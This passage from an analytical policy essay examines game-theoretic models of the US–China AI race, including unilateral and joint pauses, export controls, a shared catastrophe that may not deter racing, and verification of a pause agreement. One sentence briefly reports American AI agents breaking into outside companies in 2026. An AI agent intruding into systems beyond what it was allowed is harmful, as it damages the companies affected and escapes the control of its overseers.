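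Even so, the common rule that did best in Gan's domestic model, with 0.06 percent for capability research, falls below this minimum. If a foreign rival were racing, the follower would take the lead after about 14 months.

### Domestic rules with a foreign rival

In Gan's scenario, the follower races regardless of what the leader does. It gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and its systems can also cause a catastrophe. The table shows how rules in the leading country change the chance of catastrophe. The first three columns of figures assume that all danger ends when one country completes takeoff. Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

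| Rule in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Chance if each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Delay before research can use new models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of computing power on safety, no speed limit | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
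| 2.5% on capability research, 5% on safety | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| 5% on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability research, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

Under the risk ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to keep the monthly hazard below a limit and uses the computing power it saves for safety research. Under the delay, the leader's researchers must use models that are a fixed number of months old. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a mild version of such a delay.

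If the leader were alone, both rules would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent, the ceiling to 65 and the delay to 68. With a follower racing, they raise it from 80 percent, the ceiling to 97 and the delay to 87.

Restraint can backfire because both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of takeoff. Early on, models are weak enough to stay under the ceiling, and one that is a few months old is almost as useful for research as the newest. Later, models improve quickly and the monthly hazard is high, so the rules hold the leader back and the follower catches up. Two highly dangerous programmes then run at the same time, and the follower obeys no rule and has learned less about safety.

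If the leader limits capability research to a fixed share of its computing power, it spreads the delay over the whole period. Much of the delay comes while models are still weak and the follower is well behind, and the leader learns more about safety before it builds anything very dangerous. When the leader devotes 5 percent to capability research and 25 percent to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent. This works better than slower rules with the ordinary share for safety, which Gan attributes to the extra safety research. But a leader can also go too slowly. If it devotes 0.85 percent to capability research, its own AI accounts for only 4 percentage points of the risk, while the follower's accounts for 64.

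The 12-month pause does best, provided it comes at the start of takeoff. It leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, close to the 27 percent if both countries paused for that long. But it uses up the leader's whole lead. If the leader used the pause to serve customers instead of doing safety research, the risk would be 71 percent. And if takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, even the best-timed pause would leave a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

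### When the danger ends

The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other's from doing harm. This assumption favours a leader that finishes quickly, and Gan presents it as one that the model does not justify.

Without that assumption, as the last column shows, the risk ceiling and the research delay no longer backfire, but they barely help. The chance of catastrophe is 99 percent without either rule, 99 percent with the ceiling and 97 percent with the delay. The 12-month pause helps only slightly more. The slowest rule in the table now does best, lowering the chance to 67 percent, because a slow leader gives the follower less to copy and more time to learn about safety. Before choosing a rule, a government would need to know something nobody yet knows, which is whether finishing first would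 let it make its rival's AI harmless.

If the follower's AI stays dangerous, the leader also has a strong reason to help make it safer. When both countries run to completion, the risk after the 12-month pause falls from 94 to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader. It falls to 47 percent if the follower instead keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

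Another important simplification is that the follower never responds to the leader. In Gan's domestic model, rivals slowed down somewhat when one developer almost stopped. A foreign government might do the same, or it might see the pause as its chance to win and put more money into the race.

### Slowing the follower

A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower down. Gan treats better security for the leader's algorithms as reducing diffusion, and hardware restrictions as reducing the follower's own research.

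| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe after the leader's longest safe pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Speed of own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

"Safe" here means only that the follower does not overtake the leader. The percentages are again calculated as if danger ends with the first arrival. Halving diffusion has the largest effect in the table partly because it is a bigger change than the others. A 10 percent cut in diffusion and a 10 percent cut in the follower's own research would each add about 0.6 months.

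Gan doesn't discuss what these measures would cost or whether they are possible. A company that restricts access to its methods to keep capabilities from spreading may also find it harder to publish the safety findings that would make the follower less dangerous.

### What governments know about each other

Governments often misjudge how far their rivals have got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that trade safety for speed. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state's performance is its capability minus its precautions, but here the better performer is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness, *m*. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 88 percent if *m* is 10.

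A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is enmity. When η is 1, a state thinks its rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so it has little reason to take precautions except to protect its own victory. States take fewer precautions as enmity rises. They also take fewer when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then controls only part of the danger.

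If states keep their capabilities secret, the weaker ones are the dangerous ones, because they cut corners to make up for their weakness. A state that wrongly believes it is behind may do the same. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles, when it had 40 itself.

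As in the same authors' earlier paper, making capabilities public is more dangerous than secrecy only if a small lead is likely to decide the race. In one simulation, the turning point is an *m* of 6, at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. Above that value, states that learn the race is close drop their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. The United States had not been hurrying, but it launched its own satellite within four months. Secrecy and publicity both sped up the rivalry that year, so it would have been hard to predict which policy was safer.

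The model doesn't include pauses, but it suggests how one could backfire. A leader that announces a halt lets its rival get close and know that it is close. If a small lead decides the race, both countries then have the most reason to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models technology races between states, points to a similar danger. In its model, a country that is behind waits to deploy a dangerous technology until it has drawn level, if it is fairly weak or the rivalry is only moderate. A long halt by the leader would give that country the chance to draw level.

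One state's caution can also make another more cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state takes fewer precautions when its rival is less worried about disasters, even if the state itself is very worried about them. This makes caution a strategic complement, so if a country could convince its rival that it feared a disaster, the rival would have a reason to be more careful.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter

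Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that governments may keep racing no matter how bad the possible disaster is, if it would hit the winner and the loser equally.

Suppose either of two countries can deploy a powerful AI that has a 50 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the country that deployed it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it is unsafe, each country loses 200. The country that deploys it also loses 10 either way. The country that goes first can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10, or −60. A country that waits while its rival goes first can expect −0.5 × 200, or −100. If its rival would otherwise deploy, a country therefore does better by 40 if it goes first, even though it can expect to lose 60.

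If each country lost 2,000 in the disaster instead, the payoffs would be −960 for going first and −1,000 for waiting, so going first would still be better by 40. The size of the disaster doesn't affect this difference because the country that waits is just as exposed to it.

Tan calls the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the first version of the example, it covers any prize worth between 20 and 220. A worse disaster raises the upper limit but doesn't change the lower one. Tan therefore doubts that a serious but survivable AI accident would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

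An accident that makes governments more afraid of disaster could speed up the race if each trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. Going first is then better by 70 if the harm from a disaster is 200, and by 250 if the harm is 2,000. So a government has more reason to hurry if it expects a disaster to do more harm. Amodei uses the same reasoning when he argues that careful companies should not leave the frontier to authoritarian states.

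Tan proposes that whoever deploys an uncertified AI should forfeit a large deposit, or that the winner should share its gains. In the example, removing the incentive to deploy too early would require guaranteeing the loser about 48 percent of the gains. A regulator could demand such a deposit from a company, but no authority could collect one from the United States or China.

The result depends on a country that waits getting −100 because its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −60. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead. Tan accepts that a country would wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself if it could verify that its rival was still far from deploying. The model gives a good reason why a government would refuse to stop alone, but it doesn't rule out two governments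 stopping together.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organization RAND, examines the choice two governments face before either has started to race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each government can either develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, *c*.

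Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. If both are careful, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − *c*, or 80 − *c*. It gains from accelerating only if *c* is below 20. In general, if *x* is the careful country's chance of winning, the dividing line is

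*c* = (0.5 − *x*) × (value of being first − value of being second)

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma below that line and a stag hunt above it, where each prefers to be careful if the other is. But if the rival accelerates, a country gets 60 − *c* by accelerating too and 40 − *c* by staying careful. The danger, *c*, lowers both payoffs equally, as in Tan's model, so joint racing remains stable however large *c* is.

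Governments can change course before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with repeated rounds, in which governments earn something from AI each round. If careful development earns more than accelerating during those rounds, it can become stable even where a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. With the same numbers and *c* at 10, careful development has to earn at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 10 more if the chance is 50 percent. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as governments come to believe that AGI is close.

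*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. In the paper's model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses to make its system safe is less likely to win, but causes no catastrophe if it does. So a country's caution can prevent a disaster even if its rival races.

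A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the cost of a catastrophe measured in the same units. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the better performer is very likely to win (the authors' uncertainty setting is 0.1). Their formulas then give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
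- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If a country that loses safely still gets 30 percent of the prize, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Becoming less afraid of losing might therefore be enough for governments to stop racing, even if they don't become more afraid of AI.

When one country is ahead, it may be rational for it to pause even though the other keeps racing. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both pause or both race, and *C* is 2. If the leader pauses, the follower still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 5 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. The leader's pause lowers its own chance of winning but makes everyone safer. Gan finds the opposite effect on safety for some rules, because in his model the follower's AI can cause a catastrophe before anyone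 has won.

| | Best reply if the rival races | Best reply if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Race | Wait until deployment is worth its risks |
| Abraham and colleagues | Race | Hold back if the shared cost outweighs the gain from racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race unless a catastrophe would be many times worse than losing | Hold back at a much lower cost of catastrophe |

Joint restraint is possible in all three models. They differ on whether restraint helps a government whose rival is already racing, because they rest on different assumptions about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates all of the danger, so the other's caution is wasted. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second reckless country added to the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gains by slowing down when the hazard is high. They modelled companies,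 but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Roussel and colleagues probably make restraint look too attractive. They assume a pause removes all danger and that somebody then wins safely. If years of safety research still left a 10 percent risk, a government would gain much less by waiting. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

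The authors also argue that governments increasingly see a catastrophe as bad enough to justify a pause. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes that followed in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that concern has grown, but we can infer little from it about how American or Chinese leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing to the other country.

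The two governments may also weigh it differently. Suppose they are equally capable, and one puts *C* at 3 and the other at 1. The first would pause if its rival did, but the second would race anyway. The first would pause against a racing rival only if it put *C* above 8.9, so it races too. A law that bound the more worried country would not change the other's choice. If both put *C* at 3, the same law could be enough to stop them both, as long as the other government believed it would last.

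## Why do governments cite foreign rivals as a reason not to regulate?

The models above treat each country as a single player, but a government consists of people with careers to protect. If a president slows American developers and China takes the lead, voters will blame the president. If nobody slows down and there is an accident, the president can blame the company that caused it. A leader may therefore reject a rule that would make the country better off, even if the rival government would match it.

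### The argument from national competition

Politicians in both American parties warn against losing to China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. Vice President JD Vance has said that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to outpace China without "European style regulations". Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind in everything, though that alone is not an argument against safety rules.

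Companies also cite foreign rivals as a reason not to regulate. Lobbyists for a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that a patchwork of laws would slow the United States in its race with China. In 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The idea makes sense only if a lead lasts long enough to be useful, rules slow developers enough to threaten that lead, and the extra speed makes the country more secure than the rules would have.

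### How large is the American lead?

Most estimates that measure the gap in months put the best Chinese models a little over half a year behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from 4 to 14. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the gap at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

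The American lead in AI looks smaller on some tests than on others. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had "all but erased" the lead after it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a test of website design and coding. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at tasks such as exploiting security flaws, which are more relevant to national security.

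Percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese AI look small. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) put it at about 3 percent. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 5 percent below GPT-5.2 when both came out in December 2025, but it also scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released more than seven months earlier. The time lag is more useful than the percentage gap to a government deciding whether it can risk slowing down.

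The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that if the United States tightened export controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It also includes an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Chinese developers have stayed closer than those figures suggest, partly by distilling American models. Chhabra said the lead could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale. But AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods.

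The gap may now be widening. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule against Chinese developers using data centres abroad, while American companies cracked down on distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the measures are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power.

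### What would safety rules cost?

In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He put the cost of testing a model for dangerous capabilities at $25 million, based on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add 0.1 percent to the training cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He added 1 percent for requirements he expected to follow, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

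Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at 10 to 1 and thought this was worth a lead of one to two years. An extra 2 percent in training costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to 1. If every tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the lead would shrink by three to six days. The table applies the same conversion to larger changes.

| Change | American advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
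|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules double training costs | 5 to 1 | 4 to 7 months |
| United States sells advanced chips to China | 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

The second row shows roughly what would happen if Alexander's 1 percent were too low by a factor of ten and ten such rules piled up, a possibility he raises. The third row uses a forecast he cites from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, about a proposal to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China. Alexander notes that some prominent opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, have also tried to loosen chip controls. Anyone who opposes a rule because it might cause a delay of a few days should be far more worried about those sales.

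Some safety rules might even protect the United States' lead over China. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander therefore thinks it is too early to know whether such rules would slow down or speed up the United States in relation to China.

His estimate doesn't cover a large slowdown. A developer can publish documents, run tests and admit auditors while it trains its next model, so these duties mainly require money and staff. If a test delays a release by a month, the developer loses a month of sales but can keep doing research. But a limit on the pace of research is meant to slow the research itself. In Gan's simplified example, a leader that stopped for six months lost 69 percent of its lead.

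Alexander left a pause out of his figures because most people who propose one want China to pause too. Since then, Amodei has called for limits on the pace of AI development within democratic countries, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the American government impose them. A legislator could accept all of Alexander's figures and still think such limits would sacrifice too much.

### Mutually assured deregulation

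In his August 2025 article, Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even as a national security policy, because each country removes safeguards to get ahead, its rival soon catches up, and both are exposed to more dangerous AI. The title refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side could win a nuclear war.

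Abiri argues that leads are short, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company released in September 2024 without explaining its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. A country that speeds up its AI development may therefore speed up its rival's too.

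Abiri's discussion of the cost of rules draws partly on research about environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness and some benefits for innovation. This is reasonable evidence about testing and reporting duties, but little evidence about limits on the speed of AI research, since no environmental rule aimed to slow an industry's research.

The best reply to Abiri builds on his point that AI spreads quickly. If China catches up within months, it will soon have the dangerous capabilities regardless of American law. A rule that stops American models from helping someone build a biological weapon achieves much less if a Chinese model with public weights will help. By adopting such a rule, the United States would have given up part of its lead for little extra safety.

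A short lead could also be decisive if AI begins to improve itself, because a country that started a few months earlier might pull further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. But they accept that the leaders in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines stayed ahead for decades because rivals could not easily copy their factories and practical know-how. AI depends on advanced chips, so export controls might preserve a lead that secrecy could not protect.

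This reply is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone, but a weak one against precautions that cause little delay. The agents that broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026 were American, and better security at American developers would have helped regardless of what China was doing. Abiri's conclusion holds up for testing, incident reporting and protection against theft, because these measures shorten a country's lead by days at most and the country that regulates gets much of the benefit.

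### Responses to the call to slow down

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing down while keeping the American lead, but President Trump treated these as alternatives. The day after the essay appeared, he suggested to reporters that he did not want to fall behind China. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also said the government already had criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

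The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted that AI needed some guardrails but said Congress would not lead on regulating its safety. He called losing the American edge to China a national security threat.

Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that Amodei and Altman could control the pace of AI without new regulation. He overlooks what a company would lose by slowing down alone. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

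The commentator Elliot Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win the AI competition by supplying the open-weight models everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thought Amodei's plan to slow AI development would hinder both. China already leads in open-weight models, so the first concern is reasonable. But reaching superintelligence first is a victory only if the winner can control it, and Amodei wanted to slow down because he doubted that developers could.

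Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI. Scribner describes this as criticism of the calls to slow down. In his published remarks, Guo criticized the treatment of China as a threat but neither rejected nor offered a joint slowdown.

Chinese state media were more hostile to Amodei. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. The newspaper is controlled by the Communist Party, so the experts it quotes show which criticisms the Party is happy to publicize, although they were not announcing government policy.

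Two weeks after the essay, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Talking about accidents doesn't require either country to slow down, so neither leader had to answer the charge that he was losing the AI race.

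### Asking for cooperation while widening the lead

Amodei wants China to cooperate on the pace of AI, but he also believes his proposed limits on chips, data centres and distillation would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic thinks these aims are compatible for two reasons.

One reason is that a lead over a rival gives a government bargaining strength. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Suppose China expects a payoff of 50 from racing freely, 30 from racing under export controls, and 40 from a joint slowdown. It would then prefer the slowdown only if the controls were in place.

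A lead over China would also give American developers room to slow down. Anthropic expects developers in a close race to release models before testing them properly, and governments to avoid rules for fear of falling behind. It thinks tighter controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. With that lead, American developers could take much of the extra time without China overtaking them.

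Chinese critics object that a safety policy of this kind looks like containment. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages.

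The objection is serious even if Amodei is sincere. An American government that cared only about dominance would also restrict chips, warn about Chinese AI and propose a slowdown that kept the United States ahead. Chinese officials therefore cannot tell from the proposal whether its supporters fear a disaster or only want to win. They would learn more from an offer to give up some of the United States' advantage.

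Export controls help in bargaining only if China can gain something by agreeing. In the example, the joint slowdown was worth 40 to China. If the controls stayed in force during the slowdown, it might be worth only 25, and China would rather race under the controls, which is worth 30. An American negotiator would need to be able to offer some relief from the controls. That becomes harder if Congress writes them into law, and Seth reports that legislators were preparing tighter restrictions in July.

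The latest controls were also badly timed. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the Commerce Department introduced its November rule to stop tactics Chinese developers had long relied on. The two governments had planned to hold their AI dialogue by that month.

### Pressures inside each country

American companies cite China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States stays ahead. Nvidia, which would profit from selling to China, argues that American sales keep China from developing its own chips. A developer that wants fewer safety rules can present its own need for speed as the country's, which makes its argument more appealing.

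Security agencies have their own reasons to hurry. Hegseth wants the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each country arms itself for defence and the other sees a threat. But security agencies also have reason to fear unsafe AI. In April 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away.

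American voters are more cautious about AI than their government. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. But few people choose a candidate based on this issue, while AI companies and their investors spend heavily on it. Trump has also used the competition argument against the public, calling opposition to AI and data centres a conspiracy that pleases only China.

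Chinese leaders rely on economic growth and technological progress, rather than competitive elections, to justify the Party's rule. A government plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Local officials can show they have met such targets much more easily than they can show they have prevented an accident. American chip controls also strengthen the case for self-reliance, which makes it harder for a Chinese official to argue for slowing down.

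Alexander writes that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to the United States. He thinks visible American concern about safety would help the more cautious side. By the same reasoning, Trump's posts in September helped its opponents.

Even leaders who want to cooperate cannot easily bind their successors. President Biden issued an executive order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and Trump revoked the order as one of his first acts in office. A later president could abandon Trump's commitments just as quickly. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. China's leadership changes less often, but no independent court or opposition party could hold it to a promise.

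A change of government matters even in the stag hunt described earlier, where being careful was the better choice only if the other side was more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. Suppose Chinese leaders think the present American government is 80 percent likely to keep an agreement, and that if it does, the next one is 60 percent likely to continue. The agreement then has a 48 percent chance of surviving both governments, which is below the threshold, so China would do better to keep racing.

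## What would make restraint between rival states hold?

Nobody can fine the United States or China for breaking an agreement, so each would keep one only as long as doing so served its interests better than breaking it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if its own terms make countries want to join and comply. Such treaties are hard to write because a country outside a treaty often benefits from it without taking on its obligations.

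### How the Montreal Protocol kept its members

In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to cut their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out would still have benefited from the ozone layer's recovery, and could have taken over the CFC business that members gave up. The negotiators therefore barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them such as refrigerators, with non-members.

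Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and losing trade with each treaty member costs it 1. A country then loses less by staying out when the treaty has 5 members, but less by joining when it has 15. This makes the treaty like a stag hunt with many players, where the hard part is getting enough countries to join at the start. To address this, the negotiators delayed the treaty's start until countries that used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it.

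They also paid poorer countries to join. From 1990 the treaty had a fund of $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India became members. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

Trade limits like these would be harder to make work for AI. The American government estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. A government that thinks slowing down would give its rival the lead has much less reason to accept limits. Trade limits also work best against countries that openly refuse to join, and do little about a member that cheats in secret.

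### How the superpowers checked each other

Secret cheating was the main worry in arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their first limits on missiles, in the SALT I agreements of 1972, covered launchers that satellites could count, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1987 they banned a class of missiles, including stored ones that satellites could not count, so they needed inspectors on the ground. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked what left the factories, so neither country had to reveal much of what happened inside.

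Gan cites an American assessment of a later treaty, START. The assessment treated verification as three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time. Detecting a violation is of little use if the cheater has already won.

Gan also cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. This problem is worse for AI, because an inspector who reads a developer's code may learn how to build its model, whereas a count of missiles doesn't tell a rival how to build one. AI's capabilities are also harder to measure than missiles are to count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, because tests of what it can do are so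 imprecise.

### The payoffs from a joint pause

In Gan's takeoff scenario, a leader that pauses alone has to restart within about 12 months or the follower overtakes it. Two countries that pause together can wait longer. A joint 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if all danger ends when the first country finishes. If each country stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance is still 79 percent.

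Gan then asks whether both countries would keep such an agreement. They promise to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research, but each can secretly break the promise. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and sole control over advanced AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, they can expect to share control equally, so surviving is worth 1 plus half of 4, or 3, to each. A country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of surviving, minus its costs.

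| This country | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gains 0.7 by advancing if its rival pauses and 0.4 if its rival advances. The only penalty for cheating is that the rival can restart. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, both countries race and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat is believable because the rival also gets 1.0 by racing, compared with 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

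### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheater in time. Cheating is then worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so it is better if *q* is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

Inspectors find evidence at random, on average *m* times a month. If they have *w* months before the cheater gets ahead, their chance of at least one finding in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32 percent when *mw* is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so deterring it takes a rate of 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation.

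Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. Gan assumes each unit of *m* lowers the payoff by 27, so the most monitoring either country will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The agreement is possible because it needs only 0.032. Monitoring at that level lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, which is still better than racing.

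A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Lowering that to 10 percent would take a rate of 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate the countries are willing to pay for. So the agreement relies on each government weighing the odds as the model assumes, and gives little protection against one that overestimates its ability to keep a secret. Even with an agreement in place, both countries would race if each expected the other to.

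### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause, neither the leader's nor the follower's best model improves. But both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and takes less time to catch up. The follower would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

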